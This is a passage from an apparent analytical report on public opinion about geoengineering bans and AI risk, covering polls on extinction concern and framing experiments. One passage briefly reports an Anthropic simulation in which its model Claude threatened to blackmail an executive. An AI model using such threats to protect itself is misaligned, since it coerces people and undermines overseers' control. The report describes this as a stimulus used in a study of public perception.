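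University scientists made a similar mistake in Alameda, California, in 2024, when they began testing a machine that sprays sea salt to brighten clouds. The city council voted unanimously against the experiment. In *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* (Federation of American Scientists, August 2026), Megan Husted attributes the vote mainly to the researchers' failure to tell residents and local leaders well in advance. She notes that a tracker of outdoor experiments from 2008 to 2028 lists only 14, of which scientists have completed three. Nearly everyone with an opinion on geoengineering has therefore formed it without seeing the technology in use.

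### Three bans

Tennessee passed the first state ban in 2024. Legislators wrote in the bill that the federal government, or others acting for it, "may conduct geoengineering experiments" by dispersing chemicals. Serrano quotes this passage in *States Are Moving to Ban Weather Modification, Enshrining Conspiracy Into Law*. The state's House of Representatives approved the bill on 1 April, the day before the Alameda test began, so the test cannot have prompted the bill.

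In Florida, Senator Ileana Garcia, a Republican from Miami, proposed making it a felony to release substances to change the weather or climate, with fines of up to $100,000. Garcia said there was "a lot of unauthorized activity" that neither the state nor the federal government regulated, according to The Daily Climate. Governor DeSantis backed the Senate's bill and criticised a weaker version in the House. When the Senate passed its bill by 28 votes to 9 in April 2025, The Blaze, a conservative outlet, told readers that it would protect Florida from "climate alarmists' shadowy and potentially deadly schemes" (*'We're not playing that game'*, 2025). Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had just named Florida among more than two dozen states moving towards bans. DeSantis signed the law that summer, and Louisiana passed a ban the same year.

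Florida's law requires public airports to file monthly reports on aircraft that might carry weather-modification equipment, and the state opened a website where residents can report suspicious activity in the sky. Hester and Segall say it has produced no documented violations. The state's environmental agency had received no applications to modify the weather in 68 years.

Legislators in 38 states have introduced 133 bills against solar geoengineering, weather modification or both since 2023. Hester and Segall write that anti-vaccine organisations coordinated some of these efforts and drew on conspiracy theories from the Covid-19 pandemic. They call the demand for oversight bipartisan, but acknowledge that progressive legislators have generally not proposed or supported the bans. The bills came from Republicans, according to *Beyond the Ban*, an article by SRM360, a non-profit that follows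 the technology.

### Republicans against the bans

Most of the bills failed. The Federation of American Scientists counts 70 introduced in 29 states during the 2026 sessions, of which one became law. It still lists only Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida as having banned both research and use.

Arizona came close to joining them. Its House voted 31 to 23 and its Senate 16 to 11 for a bill that would have let any resident report suspected solar geoengineering to the attorney general. Governor Katie Hobbs, a Democrat, vetoed it on 12 March, calling it a solution to a non-existent problem (Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for S.B. 1278/H.B. 2042*).

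Republicans stopped the bill in Wyoming. Wyoming Public Media (2026) reported that the state's House rejected it by 38 votes to 24 in February. Republicans held 56 of the 62 seats, so at least 32 of them must have voted against it. Committees in four other Republican states, North Dakota, South Dakota, Utah and Mississippi, had also turned down bans in 2025. One likely reason is cloud seeding, an old technique for producing rain or snow by releasing particles such as silver iodide into clouds. Wyoming, Utah and North Dakota have active programmes, and many of the bills would have criminalised them along with solar geoengineering. Legislators from dry farming states risked losing these programmes, and for them that may have outweighed the signals from national politicians.

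Alaska's Kenai Peninsula Borough, which has almost 60,000 residents, responded differently after a company surprised officials by seeding clouds there in the summer of 2026. In October the borough assembly passed an ordinance requiring a permit for any kind of weather or climate modification. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026), Craig Segall, who had co-written the case against bans, calls it the first law of its kind in the world.

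None of this shows what Republican voters think. Segall, who is campaigning for research under strict government oversight, also writes that Americans prefer it to a ban by 8 to 1, but the only source he gives is an Instagram video. The 2016 poll remains better evidence, and it found no party difference over chemtrails. Politicians have clearly divided since then, but it is much less certain whether the public has.

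### Why the expected supporters stayed away

The scientists' frame mostly failed to reach the public, so a rival account had little to displace. Chemtrails believers had heard about spraying years before Crutzen wrote, and most other people had heard nothing. Even so, the scientists' work unintentionally helped opponents in the later dispute. The *Wyoming Clean Air and Geoengineering Prohibition Act* (2026) opens with the finding that federal agencies, companies and research institutions have proposed, studied or undertaken experiments to alter the atmosphere, much of which is true. Crutzen's warnings about the risks had dropped out of the debate, but opponents could still point to respected scientists' proposals as proof that somebody intended to spray.

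The timing fits the party-cue account better than the first-message account. The wave of bills began 17 years after Crutzen's article, and the belief behind many of them did not differ by party as late as 2016. Among politicians, it became partisan after the pandemic, when anti-vaccine groups, Kennedy and prominent Republicans took it up. The start-ups' releases just before the wave could also explain it, but the passage in Tennessee's law is about the federal government, not companies.

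Pro-industry conservatives also have a simpler reason to dislike geoengineering, which offers only risks to someone who doubts that the planet is warming dangerously. Kahan and colleagues saw that the technology makes sense only if climate change is real, and hoped that people who liked the solution would become more willing to accept the problem. But the Republicans who sponsored the bans opposed geoengineering, and many of them also didn't accept that climate change was a problem.

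The framing had also changed. The experiment presented geoengineering as a sign of ingenuity and an alternative to regulation, while the state bills presented it as something officials and scientists do to people without their consent, which individualists dislike just as much as limits on business. Cultural cognition can explain either reaction once it is clear which meaning people have adopted, but in 2011 it could not predict which one they would adopt. The nanotechnology forecast similarly depended on guessing which sides advocates would take.

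By late 2026, some mainstream environmental groups were openly calling for more research, according to Hiar (2026), in *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*, and in October more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a summit on intervening in the climate. Meanwhile, The GeoFight, a conservative group founded by a few lawyers in February, was preparing to sue start-ups while raising money from followers who believe in chemtrails (Hiar (2026), in *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification*).

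In July George David Banks, a former energy adviser to President Trump, had offered Republicans almost the same message as the news story in the 2011 experiment. He called sunlight reflection an "insurance policy" that would temporarily allow continued use of fossil fuels (Solar Geoengineering Updates, 2026). A Republican was now making the pro-industry case to other Republicans, but he had to compete for their attention with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson and the former congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene, who both support The GeoFight.

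## The early AI warnings, from 2014 to 2023

Most people got a story about AI from films before they got one from any laboratory, much as many people had heard of chemtrails before they heard of solar geoengineering. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer starts a nuclear war, and its robots hunt the survivors. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans to describe the risks of AI in their own words. Eileen Yam, who directs its science and society research, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in 2025 that a notable share of the answers mentioned these two films. She could not recall a feature film about a sinister smartphone, and thinks films "primed" people culturally for AI in a way that did not happen with earlier inventions.

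Americans were wary of AI early on. When a polling firm asked in 1987 whether computers with artificial intelligence would do society more good or more harm, 39% said more harm and 20% said more good. When the Monmouth University Poll (2023) repeated the question, 42% said more harm and 11% more good in 2015, and 41% and 9% did in January 2023. The share expecting more harm was nearly the same in 2023 as in 1987. By contrast, 62% of Americans told Pew in 1999 that they liked having access to so much information on the internet.

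Films may not explain the difference. Yam points out that people choose to go online but often can't tell when they are dealing with AI. Someone who mentions *The Terminator* to a pollster may be using a familiar name for a worry that came from somewhere else. The risks people described most often to Pew were that AI would weaken human abilities and relationships, which neither film is about.

### Seven warnings

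In 2014 three well-known people warned that AI could destroy humanity. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine much cleverer than people might wipe them out in pursuing its goal. Elon Musk, head of the carmaker Tesla, recommended the book on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at MIT that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". In December a BBC interviewer asked the physicist Stephen Hawking about the new software that helped him speak, and he replied that full AI "could spell the end of the human race".

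Four more warnings came within ten weeks in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months. It eventually had more than 33,700 signatures, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, explained in the *New York Times* why he had left Google. On 16 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most powerful systems. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

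| Date | Messenger | Venue | Main frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 and 1984 | Film-makers | Cinema, then television | A machine turns on people |
| 2014 | Bostrom, a philosopher | Book from a university press | A superintelligent machine pursues the wrong goal |
| August and October 2014 | Musk, a company head | Twitter and a university event | A danger greater than nuclear weapons |
| December 2014 | Hawking, a physicist | BBC interview | Machines outpace humans and replace them |
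| March 2023 | A non-profit and its signatories | Open letter | Companies are in a reckless race and should pause |
| 1 May 2023 | Hinton, an AI scientist | Newspaper interview | Bad people will misuse AI |
| 16 May 2023 | Altman, a company head | Senate hearing | A powerful product needs a regulator |
| 30 May 2023 | A non-profit, scientists and company heads | One-sentence statement | Extinction, comparable to nuclear war |

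Most of the people who warned about AI in 2014 worked outside AI research, while many of those who did so in 2023 had built the technology. Neither group included a party leader. A Senate hearing could have started a partisan fight, as legislatures did over the HPV vaccine, but senators from both parties were friendly to Altman and had no bill to vote on.

The early AI warnings framed the danger in different ways. Fortune (2023) quoted Hinton as saying that it was hard to see how to stop "bad actors" from using AI for bad things. Someone who read only that would have learned that people might misuse AI, but not that AI itself might be dangerous. Hinton also said that he had left Google so that he could speak freely. O'Brien and Grantham-Philips, writing for the Associated Press, reported his remark that even his praise of Google would be "much more credible" once he no longer worked there.

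Other researchers objected at once. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, told Fortune (2023) that Hinton was passing over discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography "to worry about something farther off". Timnit Gebru, whom Google had forced out in 2020, and colleagues had already responded to the open letter by calling for action on present harms. In the experiments on opposing frames, arguments from both sides tended to cancel out when people read them together. These arguments may not have done so, because both camps thought AI was dangerous and disagreed about which danger mattered most. A reader who followed the debate could easily have become more worried about both present and future harms.

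### Who wrote about long-term risk

Newspaper readers were more likely to come across present harms, at least in Sweden. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were really about AI. Three academics classified each article by whether its main argument concerned a long-term risk (hypothetical or existential), a short-term risk or no risk.

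| Authors | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Industry and academics together | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 |

Only 11 of the 74 articles were about long-term risk, and academics wrote or co-wrote ten of those. These academics came from mathematics, philosophy, economics and other fields, and one mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of the articles. Computer scientists, the largest group of academics, usually wrote about short-term risks and never about long-term risk. After ChatGPT appeared, the number of articles on short-term risk grew much faster than the number on long-term risk.

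The sample is small, and Swedish politicians may have left the subject to the European Union, which was then preparing its AI law. One of the researchers had co-written two of the articles, including one with a headline about AI scaremongers hiding the real problems, so other team members classified those two.

Bruinsma and colleagues review studies of English-language news that suggest something similar. Nguyen found that 47% of articles centred on AI explicitly mentioned a risk, but the risks he tracked were cybercrime, disinformation, surveillance and biased data. Xian and colleagues found that coverage of systems like ChatGPT rose and fell with technical breakthroughs and policy debates, and that American articles focused particularly on business. None of these studies measured what people remembered, but they make it unlikely that extinction was the first danger of AI that most newspaper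 readers read about.

### Who agreed with the extinction statement

Several pollsters asked about the statement of 30 May in the same or nearly the same words, which makes it useful for measuring opinion. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, put it to 2,407 American adults on 2 and 3 June and estimated that 59% of the population agreed. Seven weeks later YouGov asked 1,001 voters about it for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a new advocacy group, whose *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* reports that 70% agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the YouGov result with two others.

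| People asked | Date | Number | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | June 2023 | 2,407 | 59% |
| American voters | July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | 273 | about 40% |
| People arriving for a talk at Harvard on AI and extinction | March 2026 | 89 | 93% |

The last two rows show how much the results depend on the sample. People who go to hear a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* don't represent the general public, and neither do Harvard students. Age probably also explains part of the difference between the two national polls, because Rethink Priorities found the most disagreement among people aged 18 to 24, and young adults are less likely to be voters.

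The answer options may matter even more. In the June poll 59% agreed, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral, so 69% of those who took a side agreed. A poll with no neutral option could therefore have reported about 70% without anybody being more worried. The advocacy group's poll also asked about catastrophes, slowing AI down and distrust of technology executives. Any of those questions could have made people more likely to agree with the statement if they came before it.

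Wording makes a larger difference when the questions are less alike. In 2023 pollsters could report almost any level of concern about the end of humanity:

- 76% of voters thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, in the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's poll.
- 61% of 4,415 adults thought it posed risks to humanity, in a Reuters poll described in HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity*.
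- 46% were very or somewhat concerned that it would end the human race, according to YouGov.
- 22% thought it at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, and 4% picked it as the likeliest cause of extinction, in an April poll by Rethink Priorities (2023).

Asking what AI "could eventually" do invites people to say yes, whereas asking them to choose the most likely cause makes them compare AI with nuclear war, which 42% chose. The description of AI also matters. Monmouth's interviewers described it as computers that think for themselves, and 9% of people expected it to do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities left out that description and offered a finer range of answers, and 48% leaned towards more good. Its researchers suspect that mentioning thinking machines reminds people of hostile ones, which is one way the old films could affect a modern poll.

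People's estimates of the chance of extinction were just as scattered. In June 2023, the average estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 26%, well above the typical American's answer. Half of people said 15% or less, the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% said there was no chance.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a further survey, in which a new sample gave reasons for their answers. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other problems were more important, often climate change. Another 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 22% thought AI was not a threat yet. One wrote, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages". Smaller groups thought people would always control AI (9%) or stressed its benefits (9%).

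Many of those who disagreed were objecting to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, and some of them wanted AI watched carefully. The number who disagreed therefore overstates how many people were unconcerned. Campaigners have worried that films make the warnings sound silly, but only about 3% dismissed the danger as science fiction.

### Agreement without much attention

People can agree with a statement without worrying about it day to day. In the same June poll, 68% of adults worried about AI's harms only a little or not at all in their daily lives. Rethink Priorities had asked the same question on 21 April, before three of the most prominent warnings in the history of AI (Hinton's interview, Altman's testimony and the extinction statement), and the estimate then was about 71%. A randomly chosen American in June would have been more worried than one in April 52% of the time, where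 50% would mean no change.

That comparison is the closest thing to a test of the 2023 warnings' effect, but it is a weak one. The open letter was already a month old by the April poll, and the second poll came only days after the extinction statement, so the comparison would miss any quick effect of the letter or slow effect of the statement.

Search data also suggest that few people looked further into the subject. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letter, the extinction statement and the international summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager, Adam Raine, had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. The researchers want campaigners to talk less about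 extinction and more about everyday harms, so the contrast suits their case. People may have searched for Hinton or ChatGPT instead, and searches do not show what people think.

The low numbers matter for the first-message account because, in the health care experiment, the first frame lasted when people went on to choose articles they agreed with. If hardly anybody looked up AI and extinction in 2023, such reading can't have made the frame last for many people.

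AI was not a political priority either. In September 2023, the research group AI Impacts reviewed surveys and found that fewer than 1% of people named AI as the most important issue. Almost three years later, Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

### Concern since 2021

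Pew Research Center has asked people six times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. This question is the best measure of overall concern. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited, from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
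|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Overall concern about AI rose 14 points between two consecutive surveys, from mid-December 2022 to the first week of August 2023, and then stayed level (Pew Research Center, 2026). The initial rise was 13 to 16 points in every age group. Since then, concern has risen another 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen 12 points among those aged 50 to 64, so the steady average does not show that people kept the opinions they formed in 2023.

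Other poll series moved more. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Worry about extinction also fell and then rose. It went from 46% in YouGov's April 2023 poll to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, and was back at 43% in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025). The 2023 figure may have been a little high, because the same poll asked about the proposed pause. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by September 2026 worry was well above its 2023 level among liberals but not among conservatives.

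### Warnings, chatbots or incidents

The warnings of 2014 cannot have changed public opinion much on their own. In a Monmouth University poll in April 2015, four months after Hawking's interview, 30% of Americans said they had never heard the term "artificial intelligence", and only 12% had heard a lot about recent developments. In the poll's announcement, a Monmouth computer scientist reassured readers that there was "still a huge gap" between machines and human-level intelligence. Even so, 44% of respondents were worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Nobody had asked the question before 2014, so part of that worry may well predate the warnings.

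By January 2023 the figure was 55%, a rise that sampling error would not easily explain. The open letter came two months later. ChatGPT had been out for two months, and 60% of Americans had heard of it or something like it. People who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing, which is evidence against the idea that news of any kind was driving the fear.

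The jump in concern that Pew recorded in 2023 is harder to attribute to one cause, because ChatGPT spread and all four warnings appeared within the same eight months. Personal use of chatbots is an unlikely cause. According to Yam, 34% of adults had used ChatGPT by 2025, double the share in 2023, so about 17% had used it when concern jumped by 14 points. If use had caused the whole rise, more than four in five users would have had to become more concerned. People over 65 used chatbots least, yet their concern rose as much as any other group's.

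Later figures don't support that explanation either. About half of adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024 (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026), but overall concern has barely changed. In YouGov's June 2025 survey, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, compared with 26% of all Americans. People who like AI are more likely to use it, so this does not prove that using it reassures them. Adults under 30 have become more concerned even though most of them use chatbots.

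Later incidents came too late to explain the change in opinion in 2023. They may have contributed to the rise in concern among under-30s, but they did not start it, because that concern had already risen from 39% to 47% by June 2025, two months before the reports of Raine's death. Expected job losses are a more likely explanation. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%, and the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share among all adults had risen from 56% to 70% in less than a year. Young people looking for a first job have more reason than most to think about job losses, and this expectation would be a separate cause from the 2023 warnings and the later incidents.

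The most likely explanation for the 2023 jump is that ChatGPT made AI seem real, and that months of news about it reached people who never used it. The warnings were part of that news and probably added to the concern, but the small change between April and June suggests that they added less than their fame would imply. Concern about extinction, the warnings' particular message, also fell more than general unease about AI. YouGov's measure of it fell ten points in the following year and a half, while Pew's measure of concern about AI in daily life fell one point.

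## Experiments on how AI danger is described

The warnings of 2023 reached the public alongside ChatGPT, so polls cannot separate the effects of the two. Experiments can isolate the effect of a warning because researchers decide who reads it. Some experiments measure what people believe about a danger, while others measure how much priority people give it or what they would do about it. A message can change one of these without changing the others.

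### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics of the 2023 warnings feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether this happens to individual readers, in three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain between February and June 2024. Participants saw five headlines with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk, present harms such as bias, or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

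Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms, compared with seeing no headlines.

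| Rating of present harms | Scale | First attempt | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction stories distracted people, these numbers should be negative, but only one is. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance and corrected for the number of tests, because three or four would look significant by luck alone at the usual 5% threshold. After the correction, the fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The only significant figure in the table was the rise of 0.18, the opposite of what distraction would produce. The third experiment's results rule out a large distraction effect, but a fall of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scales remains possible.

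Whatever they had read, participants thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. But many of the critics were worried about institutions from the start. Survey respondents can rate every risk highly, whereas editors, funders and regulators have to choose. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accepts the result as evidence against individuals being distracted from present harms, but notes that it leaves open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

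### From one sentence to a stack of articles

Longer texts have moved opinion further than short ones. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) gave some Americans a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", nearly the same words Hawking used in 2014. Of these readers, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who read no such sentence and 59% of those who read that AI could improve lives.

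In May 2024 Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen tested the effect of whole articles in a survey of 3,165 Americans, later published in *Science Communication*. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, and the control group read nothing else. One group also read an invented 426-word news article about AI's benefits for health care, work, public safety and education. Another read a critical article of similar length on the same subjects, with warnings about surveillance, unfeeling robots and pupils who never learn to write.

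On a seven-point scale, the critical article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points. The favourable article raised them by half as much. The critical article also reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points and increased support for federal regulation by 0.21, while the favourable one had no effect on views about regulation. The critical article also lowered readers' faith in science in general.

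These effects are large for a page of text, though probably a little inflated. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so less patient people were removed only from the groups that did. The critical article also combined so many harms that nobody can tell which of them caused its effect. Extinction was not among its main themes, so the experiment mostly shows the effect of describing harms close to daily life.

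Between January and May 2026, a reading experiment tested how people respond to real texts about catastrophic AI risk, including one of the 2023 warnings. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms, for instance by saying that a model "thinks", affects people's views of it. They asked Americans with no background in computer science for their views on AI before and after reading extracts from three articles. Of the 815 people in the final sample, 718 read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems, with or without the human terms. The other 97, in what the researchers called the "Doomsday" condition, read parts of an academic overview of catastrophic AI risks, Hinton's *New York Times* interview, and a report by Anthropic on simulations in which its model Claude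 threatened to blackmail an executive.

Hou and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors, which here measure how many times more probable the answers are if reading the extracts changed people's views than if it did not. The factor was about 147,000 for whether AI is good or bad for society and 37 for confidence in safety testing, and both views became more negative. There was moderate evidence that the extracts did not change people's views on whether AI would replace human workers, or on how much blame users and developers deserve when AI does harm. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, a central theme of the extracts.

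The finding on safety testing is weaker than the factor of 37 suggests, because the questions before and after the reading were different and every participant got them in the same order. If the second set tended to produce more doubtful answers, confidence would seem to fall whatever people had read. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable. In the main experiment, describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to people's views, which suggests that the content of a text about AI matters more than this aspect of its wording.

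### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares asked people before and after the event how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times.

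The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, although 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer twice, while 29 went up and 6 went down. People chose from seven ranges, and the researchers used the middle of each range, so the median rose by 20 points when the middle answer moved from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the change depended heavily on how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

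| Earlier familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers may be the easiest people to persuade, but these newcomers had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Their estimates were as high as everyone else's before Soares spoke, whereas half of Americans in 2023 had put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 15% or less. People who had never heard the argument and did not want to might react quite differently. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or lose interest, the published rise is too large.

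The six points also mix the argument's effect with other influences, because there was no control group. Some people change their answers when they see a question for the second time, and some give the answer they think the speaker hopes for. Comparing this audience with one that answered the same questions before and after a talk on another subject would have shown how much the argument itself contributed. The pattern by familiarity is also weak evidence, because people rated their earlier knowledge only after the event, and someone whom the talk had just surprised may well have remembered knowing less.

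### Choosing the best and the worst

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling, a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff.

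That gives 60 showings per person, so each message appeared about 3,500 times in all. The simplest way to score a message is (*B* − *W*)/*N*, where *B* and *W* are the numbers of times people picked it as best and as worst, and *N* is the number of times they saw it. A hypothetical message that appeared 3,500 times and was picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times would score 600/3,500, or about 0.17. A message would score close to zero if people picked at random. With this method, people who would otherwise call every message important have to choose between them.

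Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by the three about children, which all did about equally well. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth. The theme mattered more than the persuasive technique. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw a political remedy, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

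A ranking like this compares messages with one another and does not measure belief. Every screen produces one winner and one loser, so the average score is always zero and some theme has to come last, even if every message would get people to protest or none would. Someone convinced that AI could end humanity might still pick the message about jobs, because they know what they would ask their representative to do about jobs. Extinction can therefore rank last even though 59% of Americans agreed in 2023 that preventing it should be a global priority. Respondents are also predicting their own behaviour, which people often get wrong.

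The result also depends on which themes are tested. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the director of Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, proposed randomised tests of AI messages in Britain and the United States. The British trial took place in March 2026 with 3,467 adults, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by the founder of a technology company. On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores are not percentages of people who acted. The American ranking did not include an environmental theme, which might have come first if it had been tested. More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a prediction.

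A popular theme does not necessarily change what people think, either. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey experiment in which Anil Menon and a colleague told three groups that experts expected job-threatening AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060, respectively. The 2026 group was not significantly more alarmed than the 2060 group. Trippenbach and colleagues favour messages about jobs partly because job losses feel close, but in this experiment moving the date 34 years closer made no clear difference to people's alarm.

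### Belief, priority and the following week

The experiments give much stronger evidence that descriptions of AI danger change beliefs than that they make people put the danger ahead of other problems. Articles about everyday harms lowered people's expectations of AI, and extinction headlines made catastrophe seem somewhat more possible. The best evidence that an extinction message can make people give the danger higher priority comes from the Harvard event, where the share who strongly agreed that extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. But that audience had chosen to hear the message, and the result has the event's other weaknesses too. For the general public, results from a forced ranking and a British index suggest that present harms are more motivating.

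Almost none of these experiments measured opinions again later. Hoes and Gilardi, Palm's team, and Hou and colleagues took their last measurements in the same session as the reading, and the Harvard audience answered before going home. They therefore measured only initial effects, which shrank within days or weeks in most experiments on other subjects. The effects of the longer texts may last longer, since opinion articles kept their effect for at least a month, but nobody has tested this for AI and extinction.

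One exception concerns the use of AI by governments. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes a field experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv with more than 1,500 workers, some of whom took orders from an algorithm instead of a human manager. Weeks later, working under an algorithm had made no difference to their views on using AI in policing, welfare or education. Reading expert commentary did change their views, and the change was still there days afterwards. Sceptics who read about accuracy and consistency became more supportive, while learning about risks such as racial bias reduced support. However, a few days is a short time, and the subject was far removed from human extinction. Brewer et al. (2022) also interviewed the same people more than once and found that following technology news predicted changes in support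 for AI. They did not assign people to follow the news, so those who were already changing their minds may have sought it out.

### Which danger to mention first

Campaigners who want tighter rules for AI disagree about whether to warn first about extinction or about harms people can already see. Trippenbach and colleagues argue for starting with present harms, partly on the grounds that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and remember best what affects their own lives. They acknowledge that they inferred these psychological claims from research on other subjects and have not tested them on AI.

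Their political argument is more persuasive. Politicians rarely defy a well-funded industry over an issue that few voters care about, and voters care about children and work. A law passed after a teenager's suicide could require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits and protect whistleblowers, measures that would also help against a catastrophe. The essay on extinction as a first sentence cites a British precedent. Public anger over the death of one girl, Molly Russell, whom Instagram's algorithm had shown harmful content, helped produce the Online Safety Act, a broad law that ministers have kept extending.

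The essay also contrasts the largest protest the campaign group PauseAI had held, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which drew more than 1,800 signatures. That comparison is less convincing, because signing a petition takes less effort than joining a march, and the essay itself says that opponents of data centres object to water use, noise and power bills, not to AI in the abstract.

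There is also a moral argument for focusing on present harms, which doesn't depend on which message mobilises people. People turned down for jobs by a biased system deserve attention now, while the danger of extinction may never arise. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that people can care about both, and that the editors had ignored a basic rule of risk management, which is that a society should look into even an unlikely danger if the possible loss is enormous.

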